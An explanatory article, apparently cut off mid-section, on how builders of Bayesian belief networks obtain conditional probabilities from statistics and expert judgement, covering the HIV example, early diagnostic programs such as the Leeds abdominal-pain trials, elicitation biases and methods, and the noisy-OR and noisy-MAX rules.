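# Getting the conditional probabilities for a belief network from statistics and experts

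## What a belief network asks for once its graph is drawn

A belief network, or Bayesian network, models several uncertain quantities and how each depends on the others. It consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. Each node of the graph stands for a variable, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The tables give the strength of these influences as numbers. Researchers in artificial intelligence introduced the framework in the 1980s. *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2025) lists applications in medical diagnosis, forensic science, fault diagnosis and accident investigation.

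Experts in a field can usually draw the graph, but filling in the probability tables is harder. A network for a real problem may need hundreds or thousands of probabilities, and Renooij (2001) observed in *Probability elicitation for belief networks* that published results "hardly ever match" the ones the network's builder is looking for. Both the number of probabilities and their form already cause difficulty in a network of four variables.

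### Twelve numbers for four variables

*Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel and van der Gaag, 1995) uses a deliberately simple network for the causes of HIV infection. Its variables are needle sharing (N), sexual intercourse (I), condom use (C) and HIV infection (H), each either present or absent. A lowercase letter stands for presence, so h means that a person has the infection and ¬h that the person does not. One arrow runs from I to C, because whether people use condoms depends on whether they have intercourse. Three more run to H, from N, I and C. A variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the variable at its head, so N, I and C are the parents of H, and H is their child. The arrows of a belief network may never form a cycle.

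The numbers in the tables are conditional probabilities. Pr(h | n), read "the probability of h given n", is the probability that a person has HIV if that person shares needles. By definition it equals Pr(h, n) / Pr(n), the fraction of the population that both shares needles and has HIV, divided by the fraction that shares needles. Reversing the letters gives Pr(n | h), the fraction of infected people who share needles, which may be a very different number.

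Probability theory allows anyone to write the probability of a full description of a person as a chain of conditional probabilities:

Pr(n, i, c, h) = Pr(n) · Pr(i | n) · Pr(c | n, i) · Pr(h | n, i, c)

This factorization holds for any four variables, but it does not reduce the number of probabilities needed. The first factor requires one number, since Pr(¬n) is 1 − Pr(n). The second requires two, one for people who share needles and one for people who do not. The third requires four and the last eight, for a total of 15. Listing the probabilities of the sixteen combinations of the four variables directly also requires 15 numbers, because the sixteenth follows from the others.

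The graph shortens the chain. No arrow connects N with I or C, and Druzdzel and van der Gaag took this to mean that needle sharing is independent of intercourse and of condom use. Hence N drops out of the second and third factors:

Pr(n, i, c, h) = Pr(n) · Pr(i) · Pr(c | i) · Pr(h | n, i, c)

Each variable now depends only on its parents. As in any belief network, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Each factor has a conditional probability table, with one distribution for every combination of the parents' values (a parent configuration). The tables hold one number for N, one for I, two for C given I, and eight for H, for a total of 12.

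The HIV network saves only three numbers out of fifteen because H has every other variable as a parent. Sparser graphs save many more. Twenty two-valued variables with at most three parents each need at most 160 numbers, while the full list of combinations would need 1,048,575. Koller and Friedman, in *The Bayesian Network Representation*, add that a human expert could not judge the entries of such a list anyway, because they are tiny and don't correspond to events that people ordinarily think about. They also point out that a network is easier to extend. Suppose the builder of the HIV network adds a blood test whose result depends only on H. The list of combinations doubles from 16 to 32 and every entry is new, but the network needs just two more numbers, the probability of a positive result in an infected person and in an uninfected one.

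### How a table grows

The saving comes from variables with few parents, and a variable with many parents can still need a very large table. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the number of probabilities to be specified as the product of the numbers of values of all the parents, times one less than the number of values of the child. For H this is 2 × 2 × 2 × (2 − 1) = 8. With ten two-valued parents, the table contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distributions, and an eleventh parent doubles that to 2,048. If the ten parents had three values each (absent, mild and severe, say), the table would contain 59,049. Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, start from the same arithmetic to explain why software teams rarely fill in such tables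 by hand.

An expert who needed one minute for each of 1,024 probabilities would work for seventeen hours, and Renooij passes on the advice that a session should last no more than one hour. In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) add that each question is hard in itself, because the expert has to keep the values of all the parents in mind at once and most people have no instinct for probabilities under that many conditions.

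Data run out quickly as well. The straightforward way to estimate one distribution from records is to take the cases with that parent configuration and count how many show each value of the child. Suppose there are 10,000 patient records and ten possible causes of a symptom, each present in one patient in ten, independently of the others. Roughly 3,500 patients would have none of the causes. About 43 would have a particular pair of causes and no others, about five would have only a particular set of three, and fewer than one would have only a particular set of four. Sets of four or more causes account for 848 of the 1,024 rows. A bigger file helps. Drury and colleagues use as their test case a cardiovascular risk network whose builders had 205,087 usable health records and reported no shortage. But the records must contain all the parents together with the child, under the definitions that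 the network uses, and in fields such as volcanology or maritime safety nobody has such a file.

It would be convenient if a builder could work out some rows from others. In general this is impossible. Poole and Mackworth, in *Belief Networks*, have an example in which a fire alarm has two parents, fire and tampering. The alarm sounds with probability 0.99 if there is a fire and no tampering, and with probability 0.85 if there is tampering and no fire. With both it sounds with probability 0.5, presumably because tampering can also disable it. Nothing in the first two figures would have led anyone to the third. (Later builders did fill tables from a few rows, at the price of an assumption about how causes combine.)

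### What the builder of the HIV network could look up

Druzdzel and van der Gaag listed the kinds of information that someone might find when quantifying a belief network. Most of it does not fit the network's conditional probability tables.

| Available information | As a probability | Place in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Morbidity tables: prevalence of HIV in the US population | Pr(h) = 0.005 | None |
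| Rough frequency of intercourse | Pr(i) | The table for I |
| Rough frequency of condom use during intercourse | Pr(c \| i) | One of two entries for C |
| People use condoms mainly during intercourse | Pr(¬i \| c) close to 0 | None directly, but it implies that Pr(c \| ¬i) is close to 0 |
| Studies of needle sharing among intravenous drug users | Help with Pr(n) | The table for N, after conversion to the whole population |
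| Statistics on how infected people contracted HIV | Pr(n \| h), Pr(i \| h), perhaps Pr(i, c \| h) and Pr(i, ¬c \| h) | None |
| Needle sharing carries a higher risk than intercourse | Pr(h \| n) > Pr(h \| i) | None |
| Drug users are few beside the sexually active population | Pr(i) > Pr(n) | Compares two entries without fixing either |

The four numbers for N, I and C have at least a rough source, but the eight numbers in the table for H have no direct source. One entry in that table, for example, is Pr(h | n, i, ¬c), the probability of infection among people who share needles, have intercourse and do not use condoms. The morbidity table gives only the prevalence for the whole population. The statistics on infected people give the probability of a behaviour given infection, while the table needs the probability of infection given behaviour. The ordering compares two probabilities without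 giving a value for either. Druzdzel and van der Gaag use such orderings as constraints that rule out some of the possible tables, but these constraints do not give the values of the entries.

Van der Gaag and Renooij describe the same mismatch in medicine generally. The literature often reports how common a symptom is among people with a disease, but much less reliably how common it is among people without it, although the symptom's table needs both. There are usually no figures for intermediate states of a disease that no one can observe.

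### Turning a statistic round

Part of the mismatch yields to algebra. The share of the population that both has HIV and shares needles is Pr(h | n) · Pr(n), and it is equally Pr(n | h) · Pr(h). Setting the two equal and dividing by Pr(n) gives Bayes's rule:

Pr(h | n) = Pr(n | h) · Pr(h) / Pr(n)

In the morbidity table, Pr(h) = 0.005. If 20% of infected people share needles and 0.2% of the whole population does, then Pr(h | n) = 0.2 × 0.005 / 0.002 = 0.5. In a population of one million, 5,000 people would be infected, and 1,000 of them would share needles, which is half of all 2,000 needle sharers.

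If Pr(n) is 0.004 instead, the 1,000 infected needle sharers are a quarter of 4,000, and Pr(h | n) falls to 0.25. The difference between 0.2% and 0.4% of a population is easily within the error of an estimate for a hidden and illegal activity. Studies of drug users measure sharing among users, so Pr(n) also depends on how many users there are. If 40% of users share needles, Pr(n) is 0.002 when users are 0.5% of the population and 0.004 when they are 1%. A builder with an excellent study of needle sharing but a vague idea of the number of drug users therefore gets a vague Pr(h | n).

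Pr(n | h) is uncertain too. Druzdzel and van der Gaag put it between 0.1 and 0.25, citing a statistic that needle sharing causes 10% to 25% of infections. With Pr(n) between 0.002 and 0.004, Bayes' rule then gives a Pr(h | n) between 0.125 and 0.625. Their estimate also misreads the statistic slightly, because some people who contracted HIV through intercourse share needles. The proportion of needle sharers among the infected is therefore at least as large as the proportion infected by a needle, and may be larger.

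Bayes's rule provides one check without further data. Pr(h | n) = Pr(n | h)Pr(h)/Pr(n) cannot exceed 1, so if Pr(n | h) = 0.2 and Pr(h) = 0.005, Pr(n) must be at least 0.001. If a survey estimated Pr(n) at 0.0008, then at least one of the three figures would be wrong, or they would describe different populations.

Except for the prevalence and the range for Pr(n | h), these figures are only illustrations. The example is a textbook case from 1995 and is not a guide to the epidemiology of HIV.

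Even a perfectly accurate Pr(h | n) would not be an entry in the table for H. It describes needle sharers of every kind, while the table separates them by intercourse and condom use. The two are connected by an average:

Pr(h | n) = Σ Pr(h | n, i, c) · Pr(i, c), summed over all four combinations of values of I and C

The weights are the shares of people with each combination of I and C. They are the same for needle sharers as for everyone else only because the graph makes N independent of I and C. Suppose 80% of people have intercourse, a quarter of them use condoms, and nobody else uses condoms. Then the following three sets of entries all agree with Pr(h | n) = 0.5.

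| Needle sharers who | Weight | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have intercourse with condoms | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| have intercourse without condoms | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| do not have intercourse | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a needle sharer who abstains from intercourse, the first set implies a 50% chance of infection and the third a 10% chance. Both sets fit the statistic, but networks built on them would lead to very different advice for that person. The fourth combination, condom use without intercourse, has weight zero here, so the numbers in its rows of the table make no difference, but the rows must still be filled in.

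Could the other statistics on the list settle the matter? Leave out the two rows that never occur, and six unknown entries remain in the table for H. Assume that the builder knows the tables for N, I and C exactly. The prevalence then supplies one equation, Pr(n | h) a second, and Pr(i, c | h) and Pr(i, ¬c | h) two more. Four equations cannot fix six unknowns. What the builder lacks is any information on how the behaviours combine among infected people, for instance whether those who share needles are also those who do without condoms. A single survey of infected people that recorded all three behaviours for each person would be enough, since Bayes's rule works for combinations just as it does for single variables:

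Pr(h | n, i, c) = Pr(n, i, c | h) · Pr(h) / (Pr(n) · Pr(i) · Pr(c | i))

Separate studies of the same behaviours, however large, do not add up to such a survey.

Where no such survey exists, the builder has to ask experts. Druzdzel and van der Gaag noted that experts may feel surer of the probability of a cause given its effect than of the probability of an effect given its cause, which is the kind the table for H requires. Builders still rely on experts, though. Drury and colleagues cite a review of networks for environmental risk in which 69 models had a stated source for their numbers. Experts alone supplied the numbers for 18 of these models, and experts together with data supplied them for another 41.

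## 1961 to 1981: counted cases against clinicians' estimates

Doctors had tried using experts' estimates well before anyone drew a belief network. From the early 1960s, researchers wrote programs that diagnosed patients by Bayes's rule. Homer Warner's group in Salt Lake City published one for congenital heart disease in 1961. Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979) reviewed 58 empirically tested diagnostic systems in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, and 60% of the studies used the rule. Such a program needs figures for how common each disease is and how often each symptom occurs in it. Some teams got these figures by counting cases in patient records, others asked clinicians for them, and a few did both and compared the results.

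### One disease, many findings

The method starts from a list of diseases and assumes that the patient has exactly one of them. For each disease d, the program multiplies the prevalence by the probability of each of the patient's findings, s₁ to sₖ:

W(d) = Pr(d) · Pr(s₁ | d) · Pr(s₂ | d) · … · Pr(sₖ | d)

Dividing W(d) by the sum of W over all the diseases gives the probability that this patient has d. The multiplication is correct only if the findings are independent of each other among patients with the same disease. For instance, among people with appendicitis, those who vomit must be as likely to have a fever as those who don't vomit.

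As a belief network, this model has a disease variable with an arrow to every finding. No finding has a second parent, so the tables stay small. With seven diseases and forty yes-or-no findings, the network needs 6 + 7 × 40 = 286 probabilities. Allowing for every possible dependence among the findings would require more than seven trillion.

Where the assumption fails, the program counts the same evidence twice. In a surgical unit in Leeds in 1971, 28% of patients with acute abdominal pain had appendicitis and 49% had pain with no apparent cause. Suppose a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The products are 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224 and 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098. If these were the only two conditions, a patient with the tenderness would have appendicitis with probability 0.224 / 0.322, or 70%. A second finding with the same two frequencies raises this to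 90%. But if the second finding is only another way of noting the first, so that the two always occur together, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 70%.

Researchers disagreed about how much harm this did in practice. Rogers and colleagues cite Norusis and Jacquez, who argued in 1975 that even small dependencies between symptoms substantially increase the number of wrong diagnoses. They also cite Croft, who ran ten statistical methods on the same data in 1972 and found a 13% difference in accuracy, which he thought small compared with the effect of other factors. Programs that all used Bayes's rule ranged from 57% correct, on four lung diseases, to 100%, on easier distinctions. The choice of formula explained little of that range. Rogers and colleagues attributed most of it to the diseases themselves, but they also thought the source of the numbers mattered a great deal.

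### The Leeds trials

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon in Leeds, chose acute abdominal pain because the correct diagnosis usually becomes known, generally through an operation. Hospitals also see many such patients, and a few conditions account for nearly all of the cases. According to Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), his team checked whether different clinicians interpreted each item of the history and examination in the same way, dropped the items on which they differed widely, and defined the rest exactly. The program's probabilities came from the records of real patients.

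The first trial ran through 1971. A registrar, a surgeon still in training, examined each patient on arrival, and the researchers entered those first findings into the program without showing the doctors its answer. In eleven months the unit admitted 304 suitable patients. The program gave the highest probability to the correct disease in 279 of them, or 91.8%, while the most senior clinician who saw each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%. If anything, the comparison favored the senior clinicians, who often arrived hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program could not have correctly diagnosed ten of the 25 patients it got wrong, because eight had conditions that were not on its list of seven and the clinicians could not agree on what to enter for the other two.

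This trial could not show whether the program did better because it multiplied more consistently than a person can or because it had counted frequencies to multiply. D. J. Leaper and colleagues from the same department separated these explanations in a second trial, published in 1972. The program diagnosed 472 patients twice, once with frequencies from 600 earlier patients and once with probabilities that six clinicians had estimated. Rogers and colleagues give its accuracy as 91.1% with the frequencies and 82.2% with the estimates, so it made twice as many errors with the estimates, 84 instead of 42.

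With the estimates, the program did about as well as the senior clinicians had in the first trial. Most of its lead therefore seems to have come from the counts and little from the arithmetic, although the comparison is loose because the two series of patients differed.

The Leeds team concluded that there was no substitute for large surveys of real patients. Several researchers of the time had hoped that estimates would make surveys unnecessary, because counting cases is slow. The Leeds unit saw eight patients with pancreatitis in the eleven months of the first trial, and at that rate it would need more than eleven years to collect a hundred.

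Birk and colleagues also got better results from records in 1974, with 84% accuracy against less than 70% from physicians' opinions. But in 1971, Gustafson and colleagues had found that their program did as well with subjective probabilities as with counted ones, and that the subjective ones took less time and money to obtain. Rogers and colleagues cite all three studies and consider the case for records strong.

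The Leeds result is good evidence about six clinicians, one hospital and one group of diseases, but it does not show that clinicians' estimates are poor in general, or why these were worse. The six may have misjudged the frequencies, or they may have had in mind patients unlike those who came to Leeds. Asking them differently might also have produced better estimates. The score depends only on whether the correct disease ranked first. An estimate can be badly wrong without changing the ranking, so 82.2% is a poor guide to the size of the errors in the individual estimates.

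The counts also had an advantage because the 600 earlier patients and the 472 new ones came from the same hospital. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested a Bayes program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

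Hasman judges the Leeds program more favorably and reports that it could work elsewhere, though with some difficulty. Hospitals differ in which patients general practitioners refer to them, which changes the prevalences, and clinicians in different places use the same term for different things, which changes the conditional probabilities. A probability counted from one hospital's records can therefore be inaccurate in another, and the same problem arose in 2003 with figures taken from different populations. Hasman also cites a later British study of 16,737 patients in which diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% with the program in use. Part of that gain may have come from the program's structured form, which seemed to improve the clinicians' own diagnoses.

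### How people arrive at a probability

In the same years psychologists, above all Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, were studying how people judge probabilities. They found that people rely on rules of thumb that often work but lead to predictable errors.

Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Renooij's example is plane crashes, which seem more likely than they are because they make headlines more often than car crashes. When researchers asked surgeons for the death rate across a whole surgical service, those from specialties with high mortality, such as neurosurgery, gave a figure more than double that of colleagues from specialties such as urology, because each group had its own patients in mind. Similarly, a network builder who asks a consultant at a referral hospital how often a disease causes a severe symptom could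 get too high an estimate, since the consultant remembers the severe cases.

Anchoring means starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% from people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% from people who saw it stop at 65. The anchor in a probability table is usually the row the expert has just filled in. An expert who has given a symptom a probability of 60% for a mild disease may say 70% for a severe one, when someone who began with the severe disease would have said 90%.

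People also neglect base rates. Renooij describes an experiment in which the subjects knew that a man called Dick came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They read a description of him that fitted either profession equally well, so by Bayes's rule the probability that he was an engineer remained 30%. The subjects' median answer was 50%.

A related error is to confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. In the first Leeds trial, senior clinicians diagnosed appendicitis in 75 of the 85 patients who had it, so the probability of the diagnosis given the disease was 88%. They also diagnosed it in 27 patients whose pain had no apparent cause, so the probability of the disease given the diagnosis was at most 75 out of 102, or 74%. For a rare disease, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of ten or more. If an expert gives the wrong one for a table entry, the number will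 still look plausible, so the error is easy to miss.

In an experiment on diagnostic tests, physicians accurately estimated sensitivity (how often a test is positive in the sick) and specificity (how often it is negative in the healthy). But they consistently overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result, even compared with the answer the researchers calculated from the physicians' own figures. This is somewhat encouraging for builders of belief networks, because they need people to estimate only the inputs and can leave combining them to arithmetic.

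Overconfidence distorts the individual probabilities, especially near 0% and 100%, where an error can do great harm because the program multiplies the probabilities together. If an expert gives 0% for a finding that in fact occurs in 2% of patients with a disease, W(d) is zero for every patient with that finding, however strongly the other evidence points to the disease.

### How far to trust a stated probability

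Researchers can detect overconfidence by comparing many stated probabilities with what happened. Weather forecasters in the United States do very well on this test. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rained on about 70% of the occasions when forecasters had given a 70% chance of rain, and the match was similarly close for other probabilities. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead compared physicians' estimates of the probability of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with a cough against X-ray results. Most of the patients given a high probability did not have pneumonia.

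Forecasters learn the outcome within a day and make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year, whereas physicians often never hear how a case ended. But feedback may not fully explain the difference. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a physician who says "80%" may partly mean that the patient needs an X-ray. In *Estimating disease likelihood*, Scott (2004) lists this as a common pitfall, saying that clinicians unknowingly shift their risk estimates towards the course of action they already prefer.

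Doctors also disagree with one another. Dolan, Bordley and Mushlin (1986), in *An Evaluation of Clinicians' Subjective Prior Probability Estimates*, gave 104 clinicians written summaries of seven real cases. Even on the case with the least disagreement, the estimates ran from 2% to 82%. A range depends only on the two most extreme answers, though, and tends to widen as the group grows. Attia, Sibbritt and colleagues (2004), in *Generating pre-test probabilities*, give better evidence on the typical doctor. They sent three short cases to randomly chosen doctors in Australia and north-west England, received 819 replies, and compared the answers with the figures from validated decision rules, which turn a patient's features into a risk.

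| Case | Figure from the rule | Australian doctors within 20 points | UK doctors within 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain: heart disease | 67% | 54% | 48% |
| Swollen leg: deep vein thrombosis | 17% | 6.7% | 12% |
| Irregular heartbeat: stroke within ten years | 35% | 57% | 65% |

A doctor who wrote 50% for every patient would have come within 20 points on the first and third cases, so the better results in the table are not impressive. For the swollen leg, the rule gave 17%, and 90% of the Australian doctors were at least 30 points out, so those doctors must have answered 47% or more. Attia and colleagues suspect that the 2 cm difference in girth between the two legs misled them, since the rule counts only differences of 3 cm or more. Experience made no visible difference. Cardiologists' answers were spread as widely as everyone else's, and the doctors' characteristics together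 explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in accuracy.

Scott defended the doctors in an editorial on the study. He argued that the chest pain case gave them very little information and that its rule relied on a sign that newer evidence had cast doubt on. He also objected that the study treated a single percentage as correct, although each such figure is an average over a range of observed frequencies. These objections weaken the result for chest pain, but Scott thought the other two cases were more complete and their rules more robust. The thrombosis answers are also too far from 17% for a range around that figure to account for them.

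Sometimes one person's probability estimates are inconsistent with each other. *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision making* reports on 84 doctors who gave a probability to each possible cause of one patient's chest pain. Each doctor's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals ranged from 44% to 290%, with a mean of 137%. When people consider explanations one at a time, they tend to give each one too high a probability.

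Most of this evidence concerns judgements of how probable a disease is in one patient, given the findings. Many table entries instead give the probability of a finding given a disease, across a whole class of patients. In the one study here that tested table entries directly, the experts did better. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, in work from 1989 that went online in 2013, had three paediatric cardiologists assess nearly 1,000 conditional probabilities for a belief network on congenital heart disease, which Warner had also studied. They used the Brier score to compare the assessments with what happened in 200 babies. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

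An expert who says 90% on ten occasions, of which seven turn out positive, has a score of (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25. Of this, 0.2² = 0.04 arises because the estimate was 20 points too high, and the other 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 because the expert could not tell the seven positive cases from the three negative ones. The cardiologists' estimates were generally close to the observed frequencies, though somewhat too extreme. So specialists who answer carefully about their own field can supply usable table entries, though they tend to be overconfident.

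### Asking by way of a bet

Decision analysts, who advise companies and governments on choices under uncertainty, needed numbers from experts regardless of what the psychologists found. In 1975, Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute set out a procedure that became the standard. The interviewer first looks for reasons the expert might want to skew the answer, and explains that the task is to describe a belief, not to make a promise. The two then define the event so exactly that anyone who knew all the facts could say whether it had happened. Next, the interviewer asks what the expert is basing the judgement on and warns of the common biases. The interviewer then asks for the numbers and finally checks them.

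Suppose the entry is the probability that a patient with appendicitis has vomited before reaching hospital. The simplest technique is a probability scale, a line from 0 to 100% that the expert marks. It takes seconds, but experts favour round numbers and tend to space their marks evenly. A frequency question asks the expert to imagine 100 patients with appendicitis and say how many have vomited. Because the question states which group to count in, the expert is less likely to give the inverse probability by mistake. The wording suits recurring events but sounds odd for an event that can happen only once.

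Other experts are uncomfortable giving any number, so the analysts used a probability wheel with them. The wheel is a disc with a blue sector, an orange sector and a spinning pointer. The interviewer can change the size of the orange sector, and its share of the disc is marked only on the back. The interviewer asks whether it is more likely that the pointer stops on orange or that the patient has vomited, and adjusts the sector until the expert cannot choose.

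A reference gamble adds a prize to the comparison. The expert chooses between two bets:

- Bet A pays £100 if the next patient with appendicitis has vomited.
- Bet B pays £100 if the pointer stops on orange.

With orange at 50%, the expert takes bet A, so the expert's probability of vomiting is above 50%. With orange at 90%, the expert switches to bet B, so the probability is below 90%. The expert prefers A at 60% and B at 80%. At 70% the expert hesitates, then says either bet will do. The interviewer records this indifference point as 0.70. Alternating between low and high values, instead of rising steadily from 50%, keeps the expert from anchoring on the first value.

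The method relies on the two prizes being equal. Write p for the expert's probability of vomiting, q for the share of orange, and U for how much the expert values a sum of money. Indifference means that

p · U(£100) + (1 − p) · U(£0) = q · U(£100) + (1 − q) · U(£0)

and this holds only if p = q, whatever U is, as long as the expert would rather have £100 than nothing. A cautious person and a gambler with the same belief will therefore stop at the same point. This would not be so if bet B were a certain sum. Someone who is indifferent between £60 for sure and £100 if the patient has vomited seems to hold a probability of 0.60. But if that person dislikes risk, and values money by its square root, the equation becomes p × 10 = 7.75 and the probability is about 0.77.

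A gamble can reveal only the belief the expert already has, so if vivid cases have inflated that belief, the indifference point will be inflated too. Small probabilities are hard to judge on a wheel, where 1% takes up only 3.6 degrees and is hard to tell from 2%. For these, an interviewer can use a lottery with 1,000 tickets.

Last, the interviewer checks the answers by adding up the probabilities that should total 100%, which would have caught the doctors whose totals were 290%. Renooij recommends asking for the probability that the event won't happen as well. An expert who gives 70% for vomiting and later 45% for no vomiting has to reconsider one of them. She also recommends repeating the question on another occasion to see whether the answer changes. The best check would be to compare the answers with observed frequencies, but for many entries in a belief network no one can observe the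 event.

The gamble on vomiting took five choices to produce one number. At that rate, the twelve entries of the HIV network would take sixty choices, which an expert could manage in a session or two. In the 1990s, the builders of a cancer network found that this was impractical for thousands of entries.

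## 1986 to 1991: the first large networks and the noisy-OR rule

The programs of Warner and de Dombal had small tables because they assumed that each patient had exactly one disease, so every finding had a single parent. Patients on a general medical ward often have more than one. A patient may have heart failure, diabetes and a chest infection at once, and more than one of them may be causing breathlessness. In 1986 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a method for updating a belief network through calculations that involve only neighbouring variables. A program no longer had to run through every combination of diseases if the graph had no loops. Other researchers soon extended exact calculation to some graphs with loops.

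The probabilities still had to be specified. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) recalled the hope that assumptions of conditional independence would bring both the calculation and the specification of a model down "to a feasible level". These assumptions do not help with a finding that has ten causes, each present or absent, which still needs a table of 1,024 rows. Several teams were nevertheless building large networks by 1991. MUNIN, a network for nerve disorders, had over 1,000 variables and about 2,500 arrows. Pathfinder, which covered diseases of the lymph nodes, kept the assumption that a patient has only one disease. This is reasonable for lymph nodes, because two diseases present at the same time usually affect different nodes or different parts of a node. It is not reasonable for internal medicine.

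### One number for each cause

Pearl's networks could do without most of a long table if the causes acted separately. Suppose that fever has two listed causes, influenza and a kidney infection. Influenza on its own produces fever in 80% of the people who have it, and a kidney infection does so in 50%. Anything else that might bring on a fever, such as a reaction to a drug, does so in 5% of people, whether or not they have either infection. This last figure is the leak. (All these figures are illustrative.)

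A patient with both infections has no fever only if influenza fails to produce one, the kidney infection fails too, and so does everything else. The probabilities of these failures are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. If the failures are independent of each other, the probability of all three together is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the patient has a fever with probability 0.905. In general, if qᵢ is the strength of cause i and l is the leak,

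Pr(effect | the causes present) = 1 − (1 − l) · Π (1 − qᵢ), with one factor for each cause that is present

This is the noisy-OR rule. With all strengths at 1 and no leak, the effect occurs whenever at least one cause is present, which is the "or" of logic. Strengths below 1 supply the noise. For the fever, the rule gives the whole table:

| Causes present | Probability that everything fails | Probability of fever |
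|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Influenza | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Kidney infection | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Both | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.095 | 0.905 |

With two causes, the noisy-OR rule saves little, since it needs three numbers instead of four. With ten causes, it needs eleven instead of 1,024, so an expert giving one answer a minute finishes in eleven minutes instead of seventeen hours. The rule also makes it easier to estimate the numbers from patient records. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, about 387 patients have any particular cause and no other, which is enough for a fair estimate of its strength.

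Marek Druzdzel, who co-wrote the HIV example, sets out the conditions for using the rule in his lecture slides (Drużdżel, in *Building Bayesian Networks*). Each cause must be able to produce the effect without the others, and by a mechanism independent of theirs. Any unlisted causes must be independent of the listed ones. An expert can often judge whether these conditions hold without thinking about any numbers.

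### Two meanings of "only this cause"

The obvious way to get the strength of influenza as a cause of fever is to ask the expert, "How probable is a fever if influenza is the only cause present?" An expert who thinks of real patients will answer 81%, because some patients with influenza would have had a fever anyway. An expert who imagines a patient in whom nothing else could produce a fever will answer 80%. Both answers are correct, but they require different formulas.

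Max Henrion, who extended the noisy-OR rule in a paper from the late 1980s (*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*), used the question that leaves the unlisted causes in place. Francisco Javier Díez later proposed the one that excludes them. The leak is the same number in both versions. Díez's strengths go straight into the formula above. Henrion's, written pᵢ, already contain the leak, which has to come out again:

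Pr(effect | the causes present) = 1 − (1 − l) · Π (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − l)

For the fever this gives 1 − 0.95 × (0.19 / 0.95) × (0.475 / 0.95) = 0.905, the same as before. A builder who mistakenly puts 0.81 and 0.525 into Díez's formula gets 0.914, which is close enough to 0.905 that the error is easy to miss.

The mistake gets worse as the leak and the number of causes grow. Suppose there are four weak causes, each of strength 0.1 in Díez's sense, and a leak of 0.2. When all four are present, the probability of the effect is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.475. An expert answering Henrion's question would give 0.28 for each cause, and putting these answers into Díez's formula would give 1 − 0.8 × 0.72⁴ = 0.785. The opposite mistake is easier to catch. If the expert answers 0.1 with the other causes excluded and the builder uses Henrion's formula, the result is −0.28, which cannot be a probability.

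Records give Henrion's number, since no one can count patients who are free of all unlisted causes. Subtracting the leak and dividing by one minus the leak gives the probability that the listed cause itself produces the effect. With a leak of 0.05, a Henrion number of 0.81 becomes (0.81 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.8. An expert can estimate either probability, provided the interviewer specifies which one.

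### Effects that come in grades

Many findings have ordered grades, such as no pain, mild pain and severe pain. In the noisy-MAX rule, which covers these findings, each cause produces some grade independently of the other causes, and the patient shows the highest grade produced.

Suppose that one disease produces no pain with probability 0.2, mild pain with 0.5 and severe pain with 0.3, and that for another disease the figures are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With both diseases and no leak, a patient has no pain with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The pain is at most mild if neither disease produces severe pain, and the probability of that is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. So mild pain has a probability of 0.63 − 0.1 = 0.53, and severe pain has a probability of 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

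If the causes have grades too, the expert gives one distribution for each grade of each cause except "absent". With ten causes and an effect, each with three grades, that makes 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 numbers, plus two for the leak. The full table has 59,049 rows of two numbers each.

### QMR-DT: five scores for 40,740 links

The largest early test of the rule drew on a diagnostic program that contained no probabilities. Physicians at the University of Pittsburgh had spent more than twenty person-years building INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic system for internal medicine, and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). For each disease, the knowledge base listed the findings that may accompany it and gave each one a frequency score from 1 to 5 for "how often patients with the disease have the finding". A separate score recorded how strongly the finding suggested the disease. The frequency score runs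 from cause to effect, as a belief network's tables require, while the other score runs from effect to cause.

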